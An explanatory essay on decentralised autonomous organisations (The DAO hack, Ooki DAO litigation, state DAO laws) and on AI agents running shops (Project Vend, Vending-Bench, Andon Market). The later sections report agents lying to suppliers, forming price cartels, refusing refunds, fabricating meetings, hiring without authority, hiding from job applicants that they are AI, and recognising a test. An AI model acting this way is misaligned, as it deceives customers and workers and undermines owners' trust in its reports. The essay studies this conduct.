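In September 2013 the programmer Daniel Larimer suggested thinking of Bitcoin as a company. In *Bitcoin and the Three Laws of Robotics*, Stan Larimer credits him with the name "decentralized autonomous corporation". Within two weeks Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded *Bitcoin Magazine* and later the Ethereum blockchain, had published his own version of the idea.

In *Bootstrapping A Decentralized Autonomous Corporation* (2013), Buterin observed that machines had been replacing manual workers for two hundred years, but managers were still human. He proposed automating management first. A program would contain the company's mission, earn revenue, pay people for jobs that needed a human, and find computers to run on. Like Larimer, he saw Bitcoin as a crude prototype. Its 21 million coins were the shares, and its workers were the computers that kept the ledger,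 one of which earned 25 bitcoin about every ten minutes. But Bitcoin had almost no information about the world except the time, and it could not take on any other work.

If the program ran on one machine, the machine's owner could switch it off or edit it to pay himself. Buterin proposed having many computers run it and accepting the majority's result. *Bootstrapping An Autonomous Decentralized Corporation, Part 2* (Buterin, 2013) adds that such a network could also hold and spend bitcoin. But spending bitcoin requires a secret number called a private key, and every computer running the program could read a key stored in it. A network of 1,000 computers could instead require signatures from 501 of them, but at about 70 bytes each these would take up about 35,000 bytes, and Bitcoin's standard software rejected scripts of more than 10,000. Buterin preferred a technique that splits the secret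 into pieces and lets the computers calculate with them without any one computer seeing the whole secret. The work grows with the cube of the number of computers, so ten computers need about 1,000 steps and a thousand need about a billion, which he thought was near the practical limit.

Ethereum, which launched in 2015, avoided the problem by letting a program hold money without a private key. The program, called a smart contract, has its own address and balance. The computers that check the ledger all run the contract's code on the same request and reject any result that differs from their own. If the code provides for a payment of 5 ether, Ethereum's currency, once three named people have approved it, the third approval triggers the payment. A treasurer doesn't have to sign it and can't refuse it, even if it is a mistake, unless the programmers built in a way to stop it.

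By May 2014, in *DAOs, DACs, DAs and More*, Buterin had broadened the idea of the corporation into the decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, which need not seek a profit. The earlier idea was closer to an ordinary company. *Decentralized Autonomous Organization*, a history of the term, describes it as having tradable shares that would pay dividends. The first famous DAO returned to that model.

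### An investment fund without a fund manager

The DAO, named after the general term, was an investment fund in which the investors' votes were supposed to replace the manager. Slock.it, a German start-up, wrote the code. From 30 April to 28 May 2016, anyone could send ether to The DAO's smart contract and receive tokens, at first 100 for each ether. The sale brought in about 12 million ether, then worth roughly $150 million.

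Anyone who wanted money from the fund submitted a proposal that stated the sum and the address to pay. The token holders had at least two weeks to debate it and could cast one vote per token. To pass, a proposal needed a majority of the votes cast and a minimum turnout. The minimum was 20% of all tokens for a small request and rose to about 53% for a request for the entire fund. Once a proposal passed, the contract would release the ether. Any profit from a project would return to the fund, and the holders could vote to share it out or reinvest it.

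People also had some control over where the money could go. Slock.it chose well-known figures in the Ethereum community as "curators", and the contract could pay only addresses that they had approved. This was meant to stop someone from buying 51% of the tokens and voting to send themselves the whole fund. Token holders who voted on a proposal could not transfer their tokens or leave the fund until that vote was over, so someone who disliked a proposal might prefer to leave without voting.

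Holders left by "splitting", which moved their share of the ether into a new child DAO that ran the same code. Slock.it included splitting to protect minority holders, who could otherwise have lost their money to any majority that the curators failed to stop.

### Paying before updating the books

When a holder split, the contract took four steps:

1. It calculated the holder's share of the ether from their token balance.
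2. It sent that share to the child DAO.
3. It paid the holder any reward that the fund owed them.
4. It reduced the holder's token balance to zero.

On Ethereum, a payment to an address that contains a program runs that program. The attacker used such an address, and when the payment in step 3 arrived, the program requested another split. Step 4 had not yet happened, so the contract still recorded the full token balance and sent the same share again, which triggered another request. With tokens worth 100 ether, twenty rounds would yield 2,000 ether. Before the contract could erase the tokens, the attacker's program moved them to another account, where the attacker could use them to repeat the process.

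A bank clerk would make the same mistake by handing over cash before recording the withdrawal, because the customer could ask for the same money again before the balance changed. Reducing the balance before making any payment would have prevented this.

On 17 June 2016 the attacker took about 3.6 million ether, worth more than $50 million and nearly a third of the fund. The ether went into a child DAO, whose code blocked withdrawals for several weeks.

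Some people doubted that this was theft. The DAO's published terms stated that its code prevailed over any plain-language description of it, and an anonymous letter, supposedly from the attacker, claimed the ether on that basis. A court could have rejected that claim even if it took the code as the contract. In the Singapore case over a cryptocurrency price 250 times too high, the majority upheld the trades because the programmer who set the price had not known that only someone making a mistake would accept it. Whoever attacked The DAO, however, had built a program to exploit a mistake in its code.

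### Changing the ledger

No court had to decide. Volunteers used the same flaw to move most of the remaining ether to child DAOs they controlled, to keep it from the attacker. Ethereum's developers then wrote a new version of the network's software. It transferred the ether from The DAO and its child DAOs to a new contract that could only pay one ether for every 100 tokens handed in.

The new version would take effect only if the people who ran the network's computers installed it. Most of them did so on 20 July 2016. A minority refused and continued with the old ledger, now known as Ethereum Classic, on which the attacker's coins stayed where they were. They thought that a blockchain was worth having only if nobody could alter its records, and that a majority willing to reverse one loss could be pressured to reverse others. Supporters of the change answered that roughly a seventh of all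 ether was in The DAO and that leaving so much of it with a thief would damage everyone.

DuPont (2017), in *Experiments in Algorithmic Governance*, classes The DAO as a failure, and as a fund it was one, since it never financed a project. Its investors still did better than most victims of fraud, because people with no legal duty to help them did so. The developers and volunteers were not officers of The DAO, and the thousands of people who ran Ethereum's computers had no contract with its investors. Many of the people who helped owned ether, and The DAO was large enough to threaten ether's price, which gave them a reason to act that they would not have had for a small fund. Nobody rewrote the ledger for users of the trading platform bZx when a thief stole $55 million from them in November 2021.

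### The SEC's report

In July 2017 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2017) reported that The DAO's tokens were securities, like shares, so under US law their sale had to be registered or qualify for an exemption. An investment counts as a security if people put money into a common enterprise and expect profits from the efforts of others. The SEC said that whether something is a security depends on the economic facts, "regardless of the terminology or technology used".

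The SEC reached this finding even though token holders could vote. Their votes were the best argument against it, because people who run a business themselves are not relying on others. However, the curators decided which proposals could reach a vote, and the holders were numerous, scattered and mostly pseudonymous, which made it hard for them to organise. The SEC considered the holders dependent on Slock.it and the curators, much as shareholders depend on managers.

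The SEC brought no charges. Its report established that a business could not avoid securities law just because it consisted of code, but left open who would have paid the investors if Ethereum's users had not changed the ledger.

### How Ooki DAO took over a trading platform

Ooki DAO raised that question more directly because its founders had chosen the structure with regulators in mind. The story appears in *Complaint for Injunctive and Other Equitable Relief and Civil Monetary Penalties* (2022), filed by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US regulator of futures and similar bets on prices.

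From June 2019, bZeroX, LLC, a company owned by Tom Bean and Kyle Kistner, ran smart contracts that let customers bet on cryptocurrencies with borrowed money. A customer who expected ether to rise against DAI, a currency tied to the dollar, could open a position that gained five times as much as ether did. The customer deposited some ether as security. A smart contract then borrowed DAI from a pool funded by other users, exchanged it for more ether on a separate exchange, locked up that ether and gave the customer a token representing the position. If the price rose, the customer could hand in the token and collect the profit. If it fell too far, the software sold the security to repay the pool. No employee handled any of these steps. bZeroX reported about $550,000 in fees by August 2021.

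The founders kept administrator keys that let them change the code, stop trading or redirect the money. They needed the keys in February 2020, when one or more anonymous users manipulated prices to take money from the platform. bZeroX paused trading and repaired the code. It could not find the culprits because it did not check its customers' identities, and it had advertised the lack of checks as an attraction.

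On 23 August 2021 bZeroX passed the keys to a DAO whose members held the platform's voting tokens. One of the founders had explained why on a call with users, saying that when regulators asked the platform to comply with the law, nothing could be done "because we've given it all to the community".

The business hardly changed, and software still ran most of it, but management moved from two named men to a group that anyone could join by buying tokens. Any token holder could propose something on an online forum. If the idea was popular, the holders took a trial vote and then a binding one through a smart contract, and individuals carried out the result. The day after the handover, the founders proposed a budget for marketing, development and legal costs, and the holders approved it. In December 2021 the group renamed itself Ooki DAO.

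### A lawsuit delivered through a chat box

In September 2022 bZeroX and its founders agreed to pay $250,000 to settle the CFTC's charges that they had run an unregistered trading platform without the required identity checks. On the same day, the CFTC sued Ooki DAO for doing the same things (CFTC, 2022).

A plaintiff has to deliver the court papers to the defendant, but Ooki DAO had no address or registered agent. The CFTC submitted them through the help chat box on the DAO's website and posted a notice on its forum. Judge William Orrick (2022), of the federal court in San Francisco, accepted this as valid delivery on 3 October.

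Two cryptocurrency industry groups and the investment firms Paradigm and Andreessen Horowitz objected. The Block's *CFTC and crypto lawyers duke it out over service in Ooki DAO* (2022) reports their complaint that the CFTC was in effect targeting everyone who had ever used the platform. Orrick replied that the agency appeared to be suing "an entity, not a technology". But after it emerged that the CFTC knew who two of the token holders were, he ordered it to deliver the papers to them as well. *CFTC Must Serve Ooki DAO Founders After Chat Box Uproar* (Jarvis, 2022) identifies the two as the original founders.

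Baker McKenzie's *Service of Process on a DAO* (2022) explains Orrick's final ruling that December. California law lets a court approve any method of delivering court papers that is reasonably likely to give a defendant actual notice. An appeals court had previously allowed delivery by email to a business that could be reached only that way, and Ooki DAO had likewise chosen its chat box and forum as its means of contact. The papers had also prompted a burst of discussion on the forum, so its members had clearly seen them. A person can therefore sue a DAO without knowing the name of anyone in it, but may still be unable to collect any money.

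### Nobody came to court

Orrick treated Ooki DAO as an unincorporated association, roughly a group of people who pursue a common purpose without forming a company. The law the CFTC enforces applies to any "person", a term that includes associations. Outsiders had argued that the token holders did not control trading on the platform, but Orrick noted that the holders controlled the keys through their votes.

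Nobody appeared for the DAO itself. A lawyer quoted in Blockworks' *Ooki DAO loses to CFTC after refusal to contest case* suggests this was because anyone who defended it in court would have identified themselves as a member, and might then have become personally liable for what it had done.

The CFTC won by default. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Default Judgment* (2023) set the penalty at $214,514 for each of three violations, or $643,542 in total, more than all the fees bZeroX had reported before the handover. The accompanying *Judgment* (2023) permanently banned Ooki DAO from the business and from trading. It also ordered any US company that hosted the website or registered its address to take the site down once the company learned of the order. Orrick thought this might be the only way to give the ban any effect. Taking the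 site down kept ordinary customers away from the platform, but the smart contracts ran on blockchains that no web host could switch off.

In a CFTC statement (2023), the agency's head of enforcement called the decision "a wake-up call" for anyone who hoped to avoid the law by setting up a DAO. The decision shows that a court will treat a DAO as a defendant, but it is a fairly weak precedent because a trial court made it with no opponent present and took the CFTC's account of the facts as true. The judgment also names no person who has to pay the $643,542.

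### Liability for voting

The settlement with the founders went further, holding them liable as the people who had controlled bZeroX and also as members of Ooki DAO, because they had voted their tokens.

CFTC commissioner Summer Mersinger agreed that the founders had broken the law but objected to the second ground. In *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Summer K. Mersinger Regarding Enforcement Actions*, Mersinger (2022) imagined two people who hold tokens while the DAO takes a single vote on something unrelated to trading law. Under the CFTC's theory, if only one of them votes, that person becomes liable for every violation by the DAO and the other for none. Token holders would therefore be safest if they never voted, even for a proposal to start obeying the law. The CFTC had taken its rule from private disputes over contracts and injuries, and she doubted that it could support a government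 penalty. She would have charged the founders with aiding and abetting, because they had set up the DAO to continue a business they knew about and had kept promoting it.

Bean and Kistner would also have been liable under her approach, which fits their conduct better because it depends on what they did and knew. It would be less useful against a DAO whose founders had really left, where the token holders might be the only people able to stop a violation.

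Private plaintiffs have used a broader theory, based on partnership law. Under California law, two or more people who carry on a business for profit as co-owners form a partnership, "whether or not the persons intend to form a partnership", and they need no written agreement or registration. Partners do not have limited liability, and Patton Sullivan Brodehl's *The "DAO Jungle" Chronicles* explains that each of them can owe all of the partnership's debts.

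The first such case came from the $55 million theft in November 2021, when a thief tricked one of the platform's developers with a fraudulent message and gained access to the platform's funds. The token holders voted to compensate some of the victims from the DAO's treasury, but a group of victims who had lost $1.7 million sued for negligence. In March 2023 a federal judge in San Diego let the case, *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO*, go ahead against token holders. The Block's *DAO token holders are plausibly liable, judge rules in bZx class action* (2023) reports that the holders plausibly owed the platform's users a duty of care. The judge relied on the holders' rights to share in profits and take part in decisions, so a holder who had never voted might also be a partner. Dechert's *Federal Court Holds DAO Members Can Be Treated as General Partners* warns that merely owning a token could make someone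 a partner.

If the plaintiffs won, they would first have to seek payment from the DAO's own assets. They could then, in principle, collect the rest of the $1.7 million from a single person who held a thousandth of the tokens. That person could ask the other partners to contribute, but would know most of them only by their blockchain addresses.

The second case concerns Lido DAO, which pools customers' ether, uses it to help run the Ethereum network and keeps part of the income. Andrew Samuels bought Lido's tokens, lost money and sued, claiming that they were unregistered securities. A company called Dolphin CL appeared in court to keep Lido from losing by default, and argued that Lido was only software. In November 2024 Judge Vince Chhabria rejected this argument at the preliminary stage, because Samuels had described an organisation run by people. The Defiant's *California Rules Governance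 Participants Are Liable for Lido DAO's Actions* quotes his reasoning that two investors, Paradigm and Andreessen Horowitz, had allegedly taken part in Lido's governance and so had plausibly carried on the business with others. Chhabria kept a third investor, Dragonfly, in the case but dismissed a fourth, Robot Ventures, because Samuels had said too little about its role. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Samuels v. Lido DAO* (2025) notes that he did not treat the lack of the usual formalities as an obstacle.

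Neither ruling ordered anyone to pay. As Matsumura and Hopkins point out in *The Legal Landscape for DAOs*, both judges decided only that the plaintiffs would have a case if their allegations proved true. Plaintiffs who use this theory will go after holders who have money and can be found, which in Lido's case means investment firms that had announced their involvement in press releases and tweets.

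The partnership theory is also hard to reconcile with the SEC's report. The SEC considered The DAO's token holders too weak to control it, so it treated them as investors who needed protection, whereas the partnership cases treat token holders as the people in charge. Samuels needs part of each view, because he says that he was an investor who relied on others and that the large holders were partners who ran the business. These claims are compatible if only holders who take an active part are partners, but if every holder is a partner, Samuels became one when he bought his tokens.

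### What states offer to DAOs that register

A DAO can avoid becoming a partnership by accident if it registers as a company, which lawyers call using a legal wrapper. Several US states have created special types of company for this purpose. Broadly, the DAO gives the state a name, a local agent and some facts about how it works, and its members get limited liability in return.

Vermont introduced the blockchain-based LLC in 2018, a company that can use a blockchain for some or all of its governance. Its operating agreement must set out the company's mission, how decentralised the blockchain is, whether the public can see it, how members vote, how people join and what happens after a security breach. In 2019 dOrg, a collective of software developers, became the first DAO to register as one, and few others have done so since.

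Wyoming's 2021 law came closer to recognising software as a manager. A DAO could register as an LLC and declare itself either "member managed" or "algorithmically managed". Smart contracts managed the second kind, but only if somebody could still update them. The company also had to identify its smart contracts publicly, and it would dissolve if it went a year without approving a proposal or taking any action. Since an amendment in 2022, management has belonged to the members, or to the members together with the smart contracts.

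The rule on updates has had too little attention. The DAO's investors could not stop the thefts of June 2016 through the contract itself, whereas bZeroX limited its losses in February 2020 because it had keys to its contracts. Anyone who can update a contract can repair it after an accident, but can also rob it. The theft of November 2021 began with a developer who had that kind of access.

Registering with a state does not protect a DAO from federal law. American CryptoFed DAO registered in Wyoming in July 2021 and called itself the first legally recognised DAO in the United States. By November the SEC had begun proceedings to stop it from registering two tokens, alleging that its paperwork was inadequate and misleading.

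Tennessee followed Wyoming's model in 2022, and Utah passed its own law in 2023. Utah's law has an unusual rule for a DAO that loses in court and refuses to pay: members who vote against using the treasury to satisfy the judgment become liable for it in proportion to their voting rights. On a $1 million judgment, someone with 2% of the votes would owe $20,000 for voting no. This reverses the incentive that worried Mersinger, since a vote to comply with the law carries no risk. The rule works only if the treasury has money and somebody can identify who owns the wallets that voted no.

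Wyoming added another form in 2024, the decentralised unincorporated nonprofit association. It must have at least 100 members and a nonprofit purpose. It can earn money and pay people reasonable amounts for their work, but cannot distribute profits as dividends. Members are not liable for its debts merely because they belong to it. This form has attracted better-known organisations than the earlier forms did. Nouns DAO, which funds projects from daily auctions of digital art, adopted it in 2024, and the token holders of Uniswap, one of the largest cryptocurrency exchanges that run on smart contracts, voted to adopt it in 2025.

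These laws help token holders more than victims. Someone who lost money to the unregistered bZx DAO can try to recover it from a wealthy token holder. If the DAO had registered in Wyoming, the victim could normally have recovered money only from its treasury, and the DAO laws do not require a minimum treasury balance or insurance. Registration does give the victim a name and an address for the lawsuit, but Orrick's ruling on the chat box has made these less useful.

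### Reyes on personhood for businesses made of code

Reyes published *Autonomous Corporate Personhood* in the year Wyoming passed its first DAO law, when several states were considering similar changes. She thought lawmakers were approaching the subject through two unconnected debates. Company lawyers asked how to fit DAOs into company law, and people who worried about AI asked whether an intelligent machine should have rights. A business that operates through code raises both questions.

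In both debates, Reyes finds the same reasons for treating something other than a human as a legal person. It can protect the rights of the people behind it or affected by it, uphold values society cares about, or be convenient, as when a company signs a lease in place of its thousand shareholders. Because these reasons do not apply equally to every business made of code, she argues that the legal treatment of each should depend on how the whole system works in practice, including the people who write, maintain and use the software.

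The cases support her on one point, that "DAO" is a poor legal category. The Plantoid, the sculpture that collects money for its own successors, and Ooki DAO both keep funds in smart contracts, but Ooki DAO also had founders who advertised it, voters who set its budget and keys that could halt trading. A rule that suited one would be wrong for the other. Orrick in effect followed her method when he asked who controlled the keys.

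Her method is harder to use in advance. A state official who registers companies checks that a form is complete but does not read the code. The system may also change a week later when someone updates a smart contract. Courts can examine the system properly, but only after the harm has occurred. A founder who wants to know whether a token will make its holders liable gets little help from being told that it depends on the context.

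The DAO laws have a more basic limit for a business that software is meant to manage. They cover votes, quorums, members' rights and the admission of new members, because the DAOs lawmakers had seen were groups of people who voted through software. The code in a DAO counts the votes and makes the payments, but somebody else usually comes up with the proposals and judges their merits. Even Wyoming's provision for algorithmic management, in its original form, was meant for smart contracts that apply fixed rules, and it did not specify what duties a program would owe if it set the company's strategy. A DAO's members need not all be human, since a company can hold tokens, and Bayern's device of two companies that own each other suggests how a founder might exploit that. But none of these laws provides for an AI agent that runs the business by its own judgment, which the 2026 proposal in Delaware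 would allow.

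## Shops run by AI agents: Project Vend and Andon Market

In early 2025 Anthropic put an AI agent based on its model Claude in charge of a small shop in its San Francisco office. The agent was told to make a profit. It decided what to stock, how to answer customers and what to charge, without a smart contract or fixed formula to set the prices. Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI models by giving them businesses to run, built the system and restocked the shelves. A year later Andon Labs opened a boutique in the same city with a manager based on Claude, which hired three people and recommended dismissing one of them.

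Most of these businesses lost money. In 2025 the agents mainly harmed their owners, by giving customers almost anything they asked for. The best models of 2026 make much more money, at least in simulations, but several lie to suppliers or refuse refunds. Owners may never look for these lies if they profit from them, although they will try to fix an agent that loses money.

### A shop in an office fridge

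Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the first month of the experiment. The shop was a small refrigerator with some baskets on top and an iPad where customers checked out. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7. It could search the web, change prices and exchange Slack messages with its customers, who were Anthropic employees. It also kept notes, because the shop's full history would not have fitted in its context window, the limited amount of text a language model can take in at once.

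Claudius's instructions said that it owned the business and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It could email Andon Labs to request physical work, which the company charged for by the hour. Andon Labs also acted as the wholesaler without telling Claudius, whose email tool could not reach the outside world.

Claudius was good at finding suppliers. When someone asked for a Dutch brand of chocolate milk, it quickly found two. It also refused requests for dangerous items. But it ran the shop at a loss, mainly because it set prices badly. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink, Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind, though six cans cost $15 online. It charged $3 for Coke Zero next to a staff fridge where the same drink was free. After an employee jokingly asked for a cube of tungsten, a very dense metal, others wanted metal cubes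 too, and Claudius quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost. The shop's steepest loss came when it bought a batch of cubes and priced them below what it had paid.

Customers also talked it into discounts. An employee asked why it gave Anthropic staff 25% off when they made up 99% of its customers. Claudius agreed and announced it would end discount codes, but was offering them again within days. Anthropic suspects that the model's training as a helpful assistant made it agree to customers' requests too readily.

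Some of Claudius's statements were false. For a while it told customers to pay into a Venmo account it had made up. On 31 March it referred to a conversation with Sarah at Andon Labs, where no such person worked, and when a real employee pointed this out, it threatened to find another restocking service. The next morning it promised to deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Its notes later recorded a meeting with Anthropic's security staff, at which it had supposedly learned that someone had modified it as an April Fool's joke. No such meeting took place, and Anthropic could not determine what had triggered the episode. An investigator relying only on Claudius's notes would have believed the meeting happened, so a shop like this needs records that its agent does not write.

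### A Cybertruck for a dollar

By late August 2025 Andon Labs had seven vending machines in the offices of AI and related companies. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) reports total sales of more than $14,000 to over 500 people. The company had tried six language models. No agent had made a meaningful profit, even though staff regularly stepped in to help.

One agent, based on Claude Sonnet 4, held a "Happy Hour" at which everything cost $1, including special orders. A customer asked whether that covered a Tesla Cybertruck, and the agent said it did. It also offered $50 of store credit for $1. A customer whom Andon Labs calls Ben ordered $50,000 of credit for $1,000, and the agent let him pay the $1,000 out of that same credit. After it deducted $13 for his other orders, Ben had $48,987 to spend without having paid anything. The agent eventually estimated that Happy Hour would cost about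 $493,345 and had brought in $40. It asked Andon Labs for guidance and then cancelled the orders.

Ben would have had trouble enforcing his bargain in court because he was plainly taking advantage of a mistake. A business is generally bound by the offers its software makes, so a customer who had accepted a smaller discount in good faith would have had a much better case. Smaller mistakes were therefore the more realistic danger to the owner.

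### What helped in the second phase

Anthropic kept its shop open and changed several things at once. *Project Vend* (2025), its December report on the second phase, describes an upgrade to Claude Sonnet 4 and later 4.5, a system for tracking customers and orders, and an inventory that always showed what each item had cost. Claudius could now browse suppliers' websites and collect payment before ordering. It still could not make payments itself, so it had to check with a person before every purchase.

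The business expanded to New York and London, and weeks in which it lost money largely disappeared. Anthropic attributes much of the improvement to requiring Claudius to look up the price and delivery time before answering a request for a new product. Claudius then quoted higher prices and longer delivery times, but both were more realistic. The effect of this requirement can't be separated from the effects of other changes, because the model, tools and instructions all changed during the same months. Employees had also begun to tire of pressing Claudius for deals, which would have raised profits even without Anthropic's changes.

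Supervision by a second agent helped much less. Anthropic gave Claudius a chief executive called Seymour Cash, which set targets and decided whether customers could be treated leniently. Discounts fell by about 80% and free gifts by half. But Cash approved about eight times as many requests for leniency as it denied, tripled refunds and doubled store credits. In one message it reported revenue of $2,649.20 towards a target of $15,000 and gave the gap as $12,287.25, which is $63.55 too low. On some nights the two agents exchanged messages until morning about "eternal transcendence". Anthropic points out that both ran on the same model and so had many of the same weaknesses. A third agent that only designed and sold branded merchandise did better, and many of its products made a decent profit.

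An AI manager that checks another built on the same model is unlikely to catch mistakes it would also make. People in ordinary companies share blind spots too, but an accountant and a shopkeeper usually differ more than two copies of Claude do.

Some of the remaining mistakes were legal ones. An employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Both agents were ready to go ahead until another employee told them about the Onion Futures Act, a 1958 law that bans such contracts. When someone reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire the person as a security officer for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage, although it had no authority to hire anyone. It also announced that an employee named Mihir had become the real chief executive, based on votes that nobody had proved were cast. Colleagues or the project's supervisors intervened each time. A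 customer of an ordinary shop would have had less reason to warn the agent about the onion contract, and might have let the deal go ahead.

Anthropic then lent the system to reporters at *The Wall Street Journal*, who had no stake in its success. According to Slashdot's *AI That Bankrupted a Vending Machine is Now Running a Store*, the reporters manipulated it into giving away all its stock, and the business went bankrupt.

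### A simulated year in the vending trade

Andon Labs tested models on a simulated vending business, Vending-Bench, before it installed any real machines. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* describes the current version, which gives a model $500 and one simulated year to run the business. The model finds suppliers on the internet, orders by email, stocks the machine and sets the prices. Sales depend on price, season, weather and the day of the week. Andon Labs added problems it had met with real machines, so suppliers may overcharge or go out of business, deliveries may come late, and unhappy customers may demand refunds. The machine's location costs $2 a day, and the run ends early if the model fails to pay for more than ten days in a row. The score is the bank balance at the end of the year, averaged over several runs.

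Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gives results from September 2026 and describes how the models behaved.

| Model | Average final balance | Conduct that Andon Labs reports |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it had not paid for, sold stock it had promised to withdraw |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its games against rivals |
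| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, hid duplicate shipments, refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers and refused refunds, but rejected collusion about thirty times |

These models can keep a small business going for a year, which the agents of early 2025 could not reliably do for a month. They also cost little to run. Computing for a simulated year cost $104 with GPT-6 Sol and $810 with GPT-6 Astra. But Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy would earn about $63,000, roughly four times the best score. The record has been rising by about $822 a month, and at that pace it would take nearly five more years to reach $63,000.

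Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the correct figure was in the model's context window at the time, or if the model's reasoning shows that it made up the number on purpose. Claude Opus 5.5 told a lie by this definition on day 200 of one run. It multiplied the prices it had been paying by about 0.79, then told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged these lower prices "for months". It had used that distributor for about three weeks. In another run, it was paying $1.35 for a can of soda and had asked for $1.00 without success. It then told a competing supplier that it was paying $1.00, and the competitor matched that price.

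In a version of the test called the Arena, several models run vending machines at the same location and can email each other. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a game between Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. They began to coordinate prices once they learned they would be competing. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon undercut it. If real shops made such an agreement, their customers would pay more with no way of knowing why, and under US law the managers could go to prison. It is doubtful whether anyone would be guilty if the managers were programs and the owners didn't know about the agreement.

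The model with the highest score never lied, so misconduct was not necessary for success. The models might also behave differently in a real shop. The instructions for Vending-Bench state that only the bank balance counts, and a sensible owner would give broader ones. Some models also recognise the test. According to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese report on the results of Claude Fable 5.2, that model recalled details of the original research paper and treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a trap and customers' complaints as exam questions. It placed orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices, bargained weakly, and came twelfth. A model that believes nobody is real may lie more freely than it would to actual suppliers. It would be worse for a model to mistake a real shop for a test, because it might then fail to withdraw a product that a customer had reported was overheating.

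### A manager that hires people

Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a boutique in San Francisco's Cow Hollow district, in April 2026. The shop pays about $250 a day for its location, compared with $2 a day for the simulated machine. The company signed a three-year lease and gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a corporate card, internet access and an instruction to open a shop and make a profit. Stan (2026) reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that Luna designed the brand, chose the stock, set the prices and opening hours, commissioned a mural and hired the staff. Luna manages the shop using email, telephone and security cameras. The shop sells books, candles, prints and games.

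Luna advertised the jobs, interviewed applicants by phone and decided whom to hire. daily.dev's *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF*, a summary of Andon Labs' own account, reports that Luna sometimes chose not to tell applicants it was an AI, because it judged that telling them would make them less likely to take the job. Luna withheld a fact that many people would want to know about a future boss and put the shop's interests ahead of the applicants', though some of them may not have minded.

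OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents with an AI-generated summary, lists other early mistakes by Luna, including false statements about the shop and an attempt to hire someone in Afghanistan. Claw Times, drawing on reports by NBC News and Business Insider, reports that Luna got the staff schedule wrong for the day after the grand opening and had to email employees to ask whether anyone could come in. When security camera images showed an employee using a phone during a quiet hour, Luna added a stricter phone rule to the staff handbook. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, said that this "feels dystopian".

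A human manager might have made the same rule after walking past, but Luna can check the images at any hour without getting tired or feeling awkward, so occasional supervision can become constant. An owner who tells an agent to run the shop well may get constant surveillance without asking for it.

### Seventeen late arrivals

Luna wrote a handbook with a rule on lateness six days before hiring an employee whom Andon Labs does not name. According to TechFeed, a Japanese site that summarises a report by The Decoder, three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days led to a formal warning, and further ones to dismissal. The employee arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts, including one when he or she was working alone and opened the shop 68 minutes late. TechFeed also reports that the employee bought snacks with the company card, ignored instructions and left the shop floor without permission.

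Luna formally recorded only six of the 17 late arrivals. Over several months it had issued warnings and arranged extra training, but it did not apply its own rule, because the handbook had "disappeared" from its memory, as Andon Labs put it. The file still existed, but a language model acts only on the text in its context window, and after months of emails and orders the handbook was no longer there. Luna would have had to search for the file, and nothing prompted it to. Claudius's notes were meant to address the same limitation a year earlier.

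In August, Andon Labs finally prompted Luna to search its memory for the shop's rules and assess whether the employee was still a good fit. MENA Startup Digest's *Andon Labs AI Agent Recommends First Employee Firing at San Francisco Store* reports that Luna first suggested a formal warning and recommended dismissal only after further guidance from Andon Labs. Stan adds that people there then reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

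Headlines around the world announced that an AI had fired a human. Andon Labs was more careful in its blog post of 14 August, quoted in The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026). The company called this the first such dismissal it knew of, but "admittedly one where we had to remind her to act". The sequence of events suggests an even smaller role for Luna. Andon Labs asked whether the employee should stay, and Luna recommended a warning. Andon Labs then gave more guidance, received a harsher answer and acted on it. Luna may well have reached the right conclusion, but it is hard to tell what it would have done if Andon Labs had accepted the warning.

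Petersson argues that the episode should ease fears of ruthless AI bosses, since a human manager would probably have dismissed the employee much sooner. That is likely true for this employee, but forgetful management is not the same as lenient management. Someone who has arrived late eleven times without recorded consequence may reasonably conclude that the rule no longer applies, and then lose the job when somebody reminds the manager that it does. A colleague dismissed after four late arrivals, because the handbook happened to be in the context window that week, would have had grounds for complaint. Other workers described having an AI manager as "nauseating and disgusting", according to Ynet's *AI agent put in charge of human workers*.

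Andon Labs, not Luna, legally employs the staff at Andon Market. It gives them guaranteed pay and the usual legal protections, and says it did this so that no one's livelihood would depend on an AI's judgment alone. The dismissed employee could therefore bring any claim against Andon Labs, which would struggle to blame the software because it reviewed the decision itself. An investigator would first have to settle some basic facts, including which model Luna ran on. Stan reports that it was Claude Sonnet 4.6, while TechFeed names Claude Opus 4.8.

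### Publicity and sales

Andon Market's early results were poor. Its founders told Good Morning America that rent was about $7,500 a month and that Luna had spent about $15,000 on stock and sold $2,000 worth. At that rate, rent alone would use up $100,000 in just over thirteen months and total about $270,000 over the three-year lease. By August the shop had not made a profit. New shops often lose money at first, so these figures do not prove that a person would have done better in the same shop. Axel Backlund, the other co-founder, thinks Luna can do each of a shopkeeper's tasks but may lack the strategic sense to combine them into a profitable business.

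The shop's value to Andon Labs does not depend on its sales. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for it except marketing for the start-up. This is a little unfair, because the company has published embarrassing details that a marketing department would have left out. But the publicity means that even a profit would have been hard to interpret, because people who buy a candle after coming to see the famous AI shop would not visit a hundredth such shop.

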